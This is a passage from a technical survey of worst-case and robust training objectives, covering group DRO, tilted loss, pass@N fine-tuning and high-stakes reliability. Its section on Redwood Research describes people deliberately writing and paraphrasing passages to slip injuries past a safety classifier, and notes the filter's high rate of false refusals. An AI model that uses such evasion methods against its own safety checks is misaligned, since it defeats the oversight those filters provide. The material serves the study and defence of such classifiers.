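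Suppose a screening model finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. A model that finds 70% in both satisfies the requirement, but it misses more cancers in the first group and helps no one in the second. Levelling down happens because the method optimizes only the gap between groups and overall accuracy. Raising recall in the disadvantaged group usually reduces accuracy somewhat, so the solution that closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy may raise recall only part of the way in that group and lower it in the other.

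Mittelstadt and colleagues consider justifications for levelling down from philosophy and law and conclude that it is rarely acceptable. In medicine, a missed diagnosis harms the patient no matter how other groups fare. They also argue that levelling down can stigmatise people and fails to show equal concern for them. They propose minimum rate constraints instead, which require a model to reach, say, 80% recall in every group. The screening model would then have to improve in the second group and could stay at 90% in the first. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and the extra recall will usually bring more false alarms.

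The objection applies only partly to group DRO. Hashimoto and colleagues compare minimising the largest group loss to John Rawls's difference principle, which judges a society by how well its worst-off members fare. By that standard, changing two groups' accuracies from 90% and 70% to 70% and 70% makes the result neither better nor worse, so group DRO doesn't reward a needless drop in the better-served group's accuracy but doesn't prevent one either. A developer could address this by using the average loss to choose between models whose largest group losses are about equal.

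Average accuracy fell on Waterbirds, but the worst group's accuracy rose a great deal, so this was not levelling down in this sense. Equal sampling on MultiNLI came closer to levelling down, because it lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.2% and worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, although the second drop is small enough to be due to chance.

### Difficulty levels as groups

The groups in group DRO can also be levels of difficulty. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by how often a language model solves them. In the usual training method, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the average for that problem,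 and less likely if it is below. Every problem gets the same weight and the same number of attempts, even after the model has learned to solve it reliably.

Panaganti and colleagues tracked how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem was right, and sorted the problems into ten levels by that rate. Problems move between levels as the model improves. They tested two methods separately:

- **Prompt-GDRO** keeps a running average of the loss at each level and gives larger updates to problems from levels where it is high. The weights grow exponentially with the loss, as in Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm.
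- **Rollout-GDRO** changes the number of attempts instead, while keeping the mean at four per problem. In theory, the best number is proportional to the square root of the variance of a level's updates. If half the problems have updates with four times the variance of the rest, they should get 5.3 attempts each and the others 2.7.

The table shows how often three sizes of Qwen3, trained on about 14,000 problems, got at least one of eight answers right on a set of reasoning benchmarks.

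| Model size (parameters) | Usual training | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, which can make any method look somewhat better than it is. They are also averages over benchmarks, so they don't show whether the worst group improved. In a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark, the worst group's accuracy on a single attempt was 33.9% with the usual training and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

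The method differs from a pure worst-group objective because the model learns almost nothing from a problem it never solves. If all the attempts fail, each reward equals the average for that problem, so the difference between them is zero and a larger weight has no effect. In practice, Prompt-GDRO moved weight towards problems on which at least one of eight attempts succeeded 60% to 90% of the time. If the attempts are independent, a single attempt at such a problem succeeds about 11% to 25% of the time. These problems are hard for the model but still give it some correct solutions to learn from.

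## Training for the worst single example

Some objectives apply the idea behind group DRO to single examples instead of groups. The harshest is the maximum loss. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the worst share of losses, such as the worst fifth. The tilted loss is a smoother alternative:

(1/t) ln[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(tℓᵢ)],

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, N is the number of examples and the developer chooses t. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, show that this equals the mean when t is 0, and approaches the largest loss as t rises and the smallest as t falls.

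### Ten losses and one wrong label

Suppose a model classifies ten photographs as cats or dogs. It gives the recorded labels probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.01. The last photograph shows a cat that someone labelled a dog, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99. The model misclassifies only the photograph at 0.4.

The losses are 0.01, 0.01, 0.05, 0.05, 0.11, 0.11, 0.22, 0.51, 0.92 and 4.61. The last two columns of the table show how much weight the next training step gives to the loss on each of the two photographs that matter.

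| Objective | Value | Value with the label corrected | Weight on the wrong label | Weight on the real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.20 | 10% | 10% |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 2.76 | 0.71 | 50% | 50% |
| Maximum | 4.61 | 0.92 | 100% | 0% |
| Tilted, t = 1 | 2.41 | 0.24 | 89% | 2% |
| Tilted, t = 2 | 3.45 | 0.30 | 99.8% | 0.06% |
| Tilted, t = −1 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.1% | 5% |

Under the tilted loss, an example's weight is proportional to exp(tℓ), which for cross-entropy is 1/pᵗ, where p is the probability of the recorded label. With t = 1, the mislabelled photograph gets 40 times the weight of the real error. The maximum and the positive tilts give the one real failure less weight than the mean does, although they were supposed to make training concentrate on the model's failures.

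Both objectives work as intended once the label is corrected. The maximum puts all its weight on the real error, and the tilted loss puts 20% of its weight there at t = 1 and 34% at t = 2.

A negative tilt gives almost no weight to the wrong label. At t = −1, the tilted loss is minus the logarithm of the average p, so it ranks models exactly as the expectation loss does. Both losses also give little weight to correctly labelled examples that the model gets badly wrong.

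#### What the model learns from a wrong label

Now suppose the training set has 100 nearly identical photographs of one cat, and one of them carries the label "dog". The model has to give all of them the same probability p of "cat". The tilted loss is lowest when

p / (1 − p) = 99^(1/(1 + t)).

| Objective | Best probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
| Mean (t = 0) | 0.99 |
| Tilted, t = 1 | 0.91 |
| Tilted, t = 2 | 0.82 |
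| Tilted, t = 9 | 0.61 |
| Maximum | 0.50 |

CVaR gives 0.9 for the worst tenth and 0.5 for the worst fiftieth or any smaller share. One wrong label in a hundred is therefore enough to make maximum-loss training produce a model that can't tell whether the animal is a cat. In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) concede that a single outlier can make the result of such training meaningless. *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range* (2020) reports tests on artificial data with 2 to 20 outliers, where minimizing either the maximum loss or the average of the largest losses pulled the boundary between the classes towards the outliers.

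### The case for the maximum loss

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler nevertheless defend the maximum loss for data with correct labels and a few rare but important cases. If 10 of 10,000 training examples show a rare situation, a model with an error rate of 0.1% could be wrong on all ten. A model that is right on the example with the highest loss is right on all 10,000. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a few rare training examples are enough for good accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

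Their algorithm works like a game between a model and a sampler. The sampler draws half of its examples uniformly at random from the training set, and the other half according to weights that grow exponentially with the model's loss on each example. The model learns from each drawn example in turn. After training, the algorithm picks several versions of the model from different points in training and takes a majority vote of their predictions. If more than half of the versions are right on each training example, the vote is right on all of them.

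This argument assumes that some model of the chosen type can classify every training example correctly. In that case, the same model minimizes both the mean and the maximum loss, and the choice between them matters only because training stops early. A developer whose network already fits every training example gains little by minimizing the maximum, as the first group DRO results on CelebA showed.

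### When a harsher objective gives the same answers

Even with clean data, training for the worst case may not change which label the model picks. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove three results about DRO in which an imagined adversary can reweight individual examples, within a limit on how far the weights can depart from equal.

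An adversary who reweights the examples to raise a model's error rate moves weight from right answers to wrong ones, and how far this can raise the rate depends only on the share of wrong answers. The model with the lowest error rate on the original data therefore also has the lowest under the worst reweighting, unless the adversary is strong enough to raise the error rate to 100%, in which case the worst case no longer distinguishes the models.

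The second result covers cross-entropy and similar losses, for a model that can represent any function and has unlimited data. One of the best models under the adversary's reweighting always gives the most probable label for every input, just as ordinary training would. With the hundred cat photographs, for example, raising t lowers the best probability for "cat" from 0.99 towards 0.5, but the answer is still "cat" at every finite t.

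The third result applies to limited models and finite data, when the model outputs a single score, as it can with two labels. Any solution that robust training settles on is also a solution of average-loss training with a steeper loss, one that grows faster on bad errors. The tilted loss with t = 1 is a simple case. If z is the correct label's lead in score over the other label, then

exp(ℓ) = 1/p = 1 + exp(−z),

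so minimising the tilted loss is the same as minimising the average of exp(−z). This is the exponential loss, which Hu and colleagues give as an example of a loss steeper than cross-entropy. They conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good, since it makes training sensitive to outliers without making the answers robust.

#### Reweighting groups instead

Their remedy is to let the adversary reweight only whole groups that the developer has defined, an idea closely related to group DRO. When the adversary's limit δ is small, and for one common way of measuring it, the worst-case error rate is approximately

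average error rate + √δ × standard deviation of the groups' error rates.

For example, if the error rate is 5% on 90% of the data and 25% on the other 10%, the average is 7% and the standard deviation is 6%. With δ = 0.5, the worst-case error rate is 11.2%.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight public data sets with linear models. The table shows four of their twelve comparisons. "Worst mix" is the error rate under the least favourable reweighting of the groups.

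| Data (groups) | Error: average loss | Error: reweighted examples | Error: reweighted groups | Worst mix: average loss | Worst mix: reweighted examples | Worst mix: reweighted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (classes) | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Blood (classes) | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Satimage (classes) | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
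| Letter (subclasses) | 17.5% | 28.0% | 34.2% | 52.1% | 60.1% | 43.0% |

Reweighting single examples raised the ordinary error rate in all twelve comparisons, though only slightly on Adult, and raised the worst-mix error rate in nine. Reweighting groups lowered the worst-mix error rate in eleven, but nearly doubled the ordinary error rate on Letter. A developer would need a strong reason to expect the mix to change before accepting a higher ordinary error rate.

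### Criterion collapse

*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends these results to many more objectives. Holland uses "criterion collapse" for cases where optimising one measure automatically optimises another. For two labels and a model that can represent any function, Holland proves that minimising the tilted loss with a positive t also minimises the error rate. A developer who adopts the tilted loss to pursue a goal that conflicts with accuracy, such as some kinds of fairness, may therefore get the most accurate classifier anyway.

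The proof does not cover CVaR, which is unaffected by changes among the smaller losses. On the ten photographs, the model could get all eight easier ones wrong, giving each correct label a probability of only 0.41, without changing the mean loss of the worst fifth. Each of those eight losses would be 0.89, below the second-largest loss of 0.92. A model can therefore minimize CVaR and still make needless errors.

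Limited models can behave very differently. Holland constructs a case with three possible inputs and only two classifiers to choose from, which always give opposite answers. Suppose two of the inputs together make up 90% of the data, and the third, an outlier, the other 10%.

| Classifier | Error rate | Average loss | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Second | 90% | 1.92 | 2.13 |

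The first classifier is confidently wrong on the outlier. The second is wrong on every other example, but less confidently, so its maximum loss is lower. Its tilted loss is also lower when t is large enough. Giving more weight to the worst examples can therefore ruin a very limited model, although it can leave a very flexible one unchanged.

Real networks lie between these extremes. Holland trained networks from scratch on four image collections, using five alternatives to the average loss, and tuned each one for accuracy on validation images. In every trial, the best setting for the tilted loss was t = 0, which is ordinary training. All five methods reached about the same test accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether any of them reduced the worst errors, because Holland chose the settings by average accuracy and did not report the largest losses. Holland accepts that tilting has helped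 in practice on data with rare classes, and attributes this to the limits of real models and optimisers.

Two of the five methods, Flooding and SoftAD, gave a much lower average loss on test images. Flooding trains normally until the average training loss falls below a chosen level, then reverses direction to raise it. SoftAD does something similar, but more gradually and for each example separately. Their advantage probably comes from preventing the endless growth of scores that makes image classifiers overconfident.

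### Handling bad data and worst cases together

Recent work tries to partly protect against hard cases without letting bad labels dominate training. One approach is to exclude the few examples with the largest losses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes this as a classical method and mentions classifiers that allow for a limited number of flipped labels. Excluding the largest of the ten losses leaves a maximum of 0.92, which is also the maximum when the label is corrected.

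Skipping the highest losses works only if the developer knows roughly how many labels are wrong. Skipping too many would also discard real errors. The developer can't tell from the losses alone whether an example has a bad label or is a rare, dangerous case that the model misjudges, so someone has to check it.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treat corrupted training data and later shifts in the clean data as separate problems. They assume that an adversary has replaced a share ε of the training data with arbitrary data, and that the clean examples may later move by a limited average distance rather than being reweighted. For the linear models they study, protecting against this shift amounts to minimizing the average loss plus a penalty on large weights, so no single example gains influence. A separate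 step uses a method that tolerates corrupted data to estimate the averages needed for training.

The method is guaranteed to achieve a worst-case loss within an error proportional to √ε of the best possible, where ε is the corrupted share of the data. Cutting that share from 4% to 1% halves the error bound. The guarantee requires a convex loss that doesn't grow too steeply, which rules out deep networks.

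*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem with example weights that respond fully to the current losses. Early in training a deep network, a high loss may only mean that the network hasn't learned much yet. The paper's optimiser, ALSO, changes the weights gradually and penalises large departures from their starting values. It can assign a single weight to a whole group of examples. The paper reports better results than ordinary training and earlier robust methods on several tasks, including some with unbalanced data.

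Tilting the loss has no effect when training uses one example at a time, because with N = 1 the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the ordinary loss. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) studies a version for this setting. The developer still has to choose a positive t to protect badly served examples or a negative t to protect against outliers.

Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, use a tuning procedure to make such choices. Their system can handle some sources of uncertainty pessimistically and others optimistically. For instance, it might train against the least favourable weights on the examples while using the most favourable reading of doubtful labels. On image tasks and on predicting which outputs people prefer, well-chosen combinations often beat the best single method, but the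 best choice varied with the task, the measure of success and the validation data. A developer therefore still has to decide what counts as success, and needs validation labels good enough to measure it.

### When a single failure is unacceptable

Averages are least adequate for a system that could do irreversible harm with one decision. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes this from the case where each decision has only a small effect. He argues in *low stakes alignment* that developers can then concentrate on average performance, because they can keep retraining the system on the decisions it actually makes, and its behaviour will change before the errors add up to a disaster.

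In high-stakes settings, a model can have a low average loss and still fail on the inputs that matter most. Suppose one input in a million is critical, and an error on it does a million times as much harm as any other error. A test set of 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of containing no critical input, so its average loss provides almost no information about the main risk. Giving critical examples a million times the weight in training wouldn't help much, because the result would depend on the few that happened to be in the training data.

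Daniel Ziegler of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses Christiano's division between two problems in his interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The first is that people may be unable to judge whether a powerful system's actions are good. The second is that, even with perfect judgements during training, the system might later fail once in a way nobody can undo.

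#### Avoiding catastrophe is easier than being right every time

Christiano argued in 2018 that such systems must never fail too badly, even rarely or on unfamiliar inputs, and called this requirement one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might prove impossible. The requirement is narrower than a low maximum loss, because the system may make ordinary mistakes on any input, such as mislabelling a cat, as long as none of its outputs is catastrophic. Many different models could meet that condition, and a cautious one could leave a wide margin around anything dangerous.

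One way to write this objective is

average performance − the worst catastrophe score on any input.

The difficulty is finding the worst input. Christiano considered three approaches:

- Adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains on them.
- Verification tries to prove that no such inputs exist, but needs a precise definition of a catastrophe.
- Transparency methods examine the model's internal workings for signs of how it might fail.

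Christiano expected each approach to fall short on its own. For example, if finding the Nth kind of failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, someone who searches for a year will find about 24 kinds, and someone who searches for ten years will find only about four more.

A commenter objected that this objective may still not express what people value in a system, because it scores each output separately and the value of an output can depend on the others. Suppose two copies of an AI system have to meet at one of two stations. Either station is a good choice on its own, but the plan fails if the copies choose differently. Similarly, one wrong character can make a program fail, after which a second wrong character makes little difference. The commenter also doubted that avoiding catastrophes can be separated from the rest of a large task. Many small decisions could be wrong in the same direction, and a vote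 among them helps only if their errors are independent.

Christiano replied that the catastrophe term is meant to stop a few extremely important decisions from dominating the average, not to solve this problem. In Christiano's view, whoever scores the outputs can account for how they combine, and predictability is a separate problem. This reply relies heavily on the scorer. It is convincing for a filter that checks one sentence at a time, but less so for a system that causes harm through thousands of individually harmless steps.

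### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research tested adversarial training on a deliberately simple task. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated the next one, and the system had to avoid introducing any new injury, which stood in for a catastrophe. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) left the language model unchanged and trained a classifier to check its sentences. The language model generated new sentences until the classifier accepted one.

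#### The threshold and its cost

Most of the reliability came from a very cautious threshold. An estimated 2.5% of the original continuations contained an injury. A classifier without adversarial training, set to reject more than half of proposed sentences, cut this roughly 800-fold, to about 0.003%.

This required a very high rate of false refusals. Out of 1,000 proposed sentences, about 25 would contain an injury, but the filter would reject more than 500, so at least 95% of the rejected sentences would be harmless.

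The refusals did little harm in this task because the language model could try again. When raters compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the unfiltered ones about 51% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Ziegler explains in the interview that the team needed a measure of quality because a filter that rejects everything never fails. But the raters judged only one sentence at a time, and Ziegler expected that a whole story written this way might become boring. A filter that refused users' requests outright at this threshold would do much more harm, since a person whose harmless request was refused couldn't simply replace it with another.

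#### What adversarial training added

The team then asked people to write passages describing injuries that the classifier would miss. Some worked unaided, and others used a tool that helped them rewrite passages. A language model then paraphrased some of the passages the classifier missed. The team added all these passages to the training data and repeated the process.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
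|---|---|---|
| Injuries in ordinary filtered text | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Without the tool, the time to find a failure tripled. Performance on ordinary text changed by only about one sentence in 100,000, well within the uncertainty, and Ziegler and colleagues describe it as unaffected. The classifier became harder to fool, but someone trying could still succeed in under half an hour.

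The two measures also differ greatly in how much it costs to find a failure. Finding one by checking random sentences would have meant labelling about 30,000 of them for about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. A low failure rate on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence about the worst case. Even a low rate isn't negligible, since a filter with a 0.002% failure rate would pass about 20 injuries in every million sentences.

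The team first publicly presented the project as progress towards preventing catastrophic failures. In a follow-up post that September, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, dmz (2022) said the tone of that first account had been too positive and expressed regret for giving a misleading impression. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing", because the team had hoped for a much lower failure rate and because other kinds of attack probably still worked. The classifier had only about 300 million parameters, and the team had only 4,900 labels for the tool-assisted attacks, so a larger model with more data might have done better. The team still considered adversarial training promising and turned to simpler tasks to study how it works.

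## Mathematics answers when many attempts are allowed

The filter for injuries in stories could reject half of all sentences because the language model wrote another one each time. The same approach often works in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can reject wrong answers automatically. The user needs only one right answer among many attempts, so a model that is usually wrong can still be useful.

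Developers commonly fine-tune language models for such work on worked answers. Each training example is a problem with one answer, and the loss is the sum of the cross-entropies of the answer's tokens. That sum equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer when sampling each token from its own probabilities.

pass@N is the probability that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

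pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The score on a set of problems is the average over the problems.

| Chance that one attempt is right | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 22.6% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | about 100% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 40 points to pass@1 and almost nothing to pass@256. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 adds less than a point to pass@1 but 70 points to pass@256.

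### More training, fewer problems solved

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model from 2024, on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on another 500. In this experiment, the model learned to give the final answer without any reasoning.

| Passes through the training set | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 |
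|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The last model is the better choice for a user with one attempt, but the first is better when the user has 256. A model with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with pass@256 falling from 68.8% to 44.2%.

On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the smaller model's pass@4,000 fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. This result needs some caution because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 4,000 attempts about 98% of the time. All four models did worse than that. When a model gives only final answers, pass@N at large N partly measures how widely it spreads its guesses. Scoring also requires a checker that already knows the answer, which someone with an unsolved problem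 doesn't have.

Chen and colleagues blame overconfidence. They tracked the probability the model assigns to the answer it produces by choosing the most likely token at each step. This probability rose throughout training, but only a small share of the highly confident answers were right. An overconfident model repeats the same wrong answer across attempts.

Easy problems contributed to the damage. Chen and colleagues calculated how a training step on new problems of each difficulty level would change a test loss based on pass@256. Early in the first pass through the data, problems of every level helped. Near the end of that pass, problems of the second-easiest level no longer helped, and the easiest made the loss worse.

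### Averaging probabilities or averaging logarithms

Chen and colleagues use two hypothetical problems, each with one correct answer, to explain how pass@1 and pass@N can disagree. The table adds the average cross-entropy to their example.

| Probabilities of the correct answers | pass@1 | pass@7 | pass@44 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | infinite |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 10% | 52% | 99% | 2.30 |

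The first model never solves the second problem, however often it tries. The second model overtakes it at seven attempts.

The last column does not fit easily with Chen and colleagues' explanation. They write that minimising cross-entropy on a training set is equivalent to maximising pass@1 there, but here the model with the lower pass@1 has the better cross-entropy. The equivalence holds for a single problem with one correct answer, because −ln p falls whenever p rises. Across several problems, pass@1 averages the probabilities while cross-entropy averages their logarithms, which penalises a probability near zero much more heavily.

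*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact relation. For one problem,

−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

The kth term in the series for cross-entropy is the chance that k attempts all fail, divided by k. Cross-entropy therefore includes the failure rate for every number of attempts, and only the first term corresponds to pass@1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards each correct attempt, maximises average pass@1. The paper moves it towards cross-entropy by dividing each problem's update by the number of successful attempts instead of the number of all attempts, so that rarely solved problems count for more. It reports that this method uses repeated attempts up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO, a standard method. This difference shows that cross-entropy is not just another form of pass@1.

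Cross-entropy can still rank two models differently from pass@N. Suppose the first model gives the second problem's correct answer a probability of 0.02 instead of 0. Its average loss is then 1.96, which is better than the second model's 2.30, but its pass@16 is worse, at 64% compared with 81%.

#### Where the overconfidence comes from

Suppose a model has two candidate answers to a new problem, one with an 80% chance of being right and the other with 20%. Always giving the first maximises pass@1. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, so it is lowest in expectation when the model assigns the answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The loss itself therefore doesn't reward overconfidence on new problems.

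The explanation that applies to image classifiers is better. A network that has memorised its training answers keeps lowering the loss by growing more confident, and it also becomes more confident in its wrong answers on new problems. The confidence measurements fit this explanation as well as they fit Chen and colleagues' own. The claim that cross-entropy lowers pass@N because it is really a pass@1 objective does not hold.

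Their argument does hold in another respect, because calibrated probabilities are not the best ones for many attempts. They prove an upper and a lower limit on the best confidence, and both fall as N grows. In the 80/20 case, the best probability for the more likely answer is 1 with one attempt but 0.52 with 16, because the model can then try both answers.

### A loss based on the number of attempts

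Chen and colleagues' remedy, direct coverage optimisation (DCO), replaces the probability of the training answer with the probability that it appears at least once in N attempts:

loss = −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N).

With N = 1 this is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger N, the slope with respect to p is

−N(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

The slope of cross-entropy is −1/p. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which DCO multiplies each example's usual gradient:

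F = Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

| Probability of the training answer | F for N = 16 | F for N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | about 0 |

An example loses most of its influence once p is well above 1/N. Focal loss also reduces the gradient on examples the model already handles well, but much more gradually.

The cut-off is so sharp that a batch may contain few examples that still affect the model. In the MATH experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced any example whose factor was below 0.3. With N = 256, this excludes every problem that the model already answers correctly with a probability above about 0.8%.

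DCO averages the logarithm of pass@N, so it doesn't exactly maximise average pass@N, but it does correct the ranking above. With N = 16, its loss is 0.64 for the model with probabilities of 1 and 0.02, and 0.20 for the model with 0.1 on both problems.

### Results on mathematics problems

After four passes on MATH, the model trained using DCO with N = 256 was much less confident than the one trained with cross-entropy. For any number of test attempts, the best model was one trained with a similar N. Models trained with a large N did poorly when allowed few attempts.

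Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, repeated the comparison with another open model, Mistral-7B.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 15.8% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| DCO, N = 4 | 15.2% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| DCO, N = 16 | 14.5% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| DCO, N = 64 | 13.5% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

The standard errors are about two points, so the 7.8-point gain in pass@64 is fairly reliable, but the 2.3-point loss in pass@1 is less so.

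Training for pass@N can lower average pass@1, even though on any one problem a change that raises pass@1 also raises pass@N. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes this to averaging over problems. The pass@N gradient for each problem is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a nonnegative number. These numbers differ between problems, so the two average gradients can point in different directions. A step that helps the hard problems can then make the model worse at the easy ones.

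#### When the model shows its reasoning

The fall in pass@N nearly disappears when the training answers include the reasoning. A model may then reach the same final answer through many different chains of reasoning, and the probability of that answer is the sum over all of them. No one can compute this sum exactly, so Chen and colleagues estimated it by sampling 64 solutions per problem during training. They discarded problems that the model already solved more than 10% of the time. They estimate that the sampling took about ten times as much computation as the training step.

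| Passes | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | DCO, N = 64 | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | DCO, N = 64 | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | DCO, N = 64 | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

Training with cross-entropy raised pass@64 by about ten points between the first pass and the third, after which it fell by less than one point. Confidence also rose much less than it did with final answers alone. After five passes, DCO still raised pass@64 by 3.4 points but lowered pass@1 by 2.1 points. Since most models now write out their reasoning, these smaller effects are the better guide to what a developer could expect.

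#### Without a checker

Someone without a checker can still sample many answers and take the most common one. Under this majority vote, a correct answer with a probability of 0.35 will usually win if the most likely wrong answer has a probability of only 0.1, so raising the correct answer's probability further helps little. Ousherovitch and Tewari adapted training to this rule by counting a vote as correct when at least k of N attempts are right. The gradient is then largest for problems near that threshold.

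When models were trained on worked solutions, a vote among 64 answers was right 23.9% of the time after cross-entropy training and 26.2% of the time for the best adapted model. The difference is only slightly larger than the standard error and far smaller than the gains in pass@64, which depend on having a way to pick out the one right answer.

### Theorem proving

Formal proofs are a realistic test because a proof assistant can check each step without a reference proof. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They tested it on 2,000 theorems from Lean's Mathlib library and on MiniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems.

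Applying DCO to whole proofs with N = 4,000 raised the success rate on MiniF2F only from 37.4% to 38.7%. Chen and colleagues then applied the factor F to each step separately, with a smaller M in place of N. Training stops raising a step's probability once it is well above 1/M, so M controls how many continuations the model gives substantial probability.

A proof of k steps then has a probability of roughly 1/M^k. With M = 8, that is about 1 in 4,000 for four steps and 1 in 17 million for eight. A wide search can therefore find unusual short proofs but is unlikely to complete long ones.

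| Training | Mathlib | MiniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (M = 1) | 55.6% | 37.4% |
| M = 4 | 56.4% | 39.0% |
| M = 8 | 56.1% | 39.5% |
| M = 16 | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| M = 32 | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| All five models, 4,000 attempts each | 62.2% | 43.6% |
| Cross-entropy, 20,000 attempts | 57.0% | 39.5% |

The best single model proved fewer than 20 more Mathlib theorems than the cross-entropy model, a difference that could easily be chance. All five models together did much better, even when the cross-entropy model was given the same total number of attempts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the different widths of search. But separately trained networks tend to fail on different examples anyway, so a fairer comparison would use five cross-entropy models.

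### One worked answer when many are correct

So far, p has mostly stood for the probability of a single correct answer. But a programming task or mathematics problem can have many correct solutions, and a training set often contains only one of them. Cross-entropy rewards the model for reproducing that one, while the user would accept any solution that passes the checker.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what a model can learn from such data. If the expert's way of choosing answers is known to belong to a small family, minimising cross-entropy works well, and the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Minimising cross-entropy can fail if the developer knows only that the rule for which answers are correct belongs to a small family.

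Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, and there are two candidate rules for which ones are correct. The first rule accepts 11 answers and the second accepts 10. Only one answer is accepted by both, and the expert always gives that one. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the first rule's 11 answers gives the expert's answer a probability of 1/11, while a model that does the same with the second rule's 10 answers gives it 1/10. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore selects the second model, however many times the expert answers. If the first rule is the true one, that model is wrong 90% of the time.

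Joshi and colleagues' alternative keeps a weight for every possible rule and gives the answer with the most total weight behind it. In this example, that is the shared answer, which is correct under both rules. After seeing the expert's answer to each question, the method

- discards every rule that counts the expert's answer as wrong;
- doubles the weight of every remaining rule that counts the method's own answer as wrong.

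With a million possible rules, each starting at a weight of 1, the total weight starts at a million and never increases. The true rule's weight doubles with every mistake, so the method can make at most 19 mistakes. The method is hard to compute, since a language model can't list every possible rule about which texts are correct.

#### A counterexample with three answers

In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) look for a remedy that fits into ordinary fine-tuning. In their counterexample, every question has three possible answers, and only the first two are correct. The expert chooses between those two at random, so the true model gives the three answers probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0).

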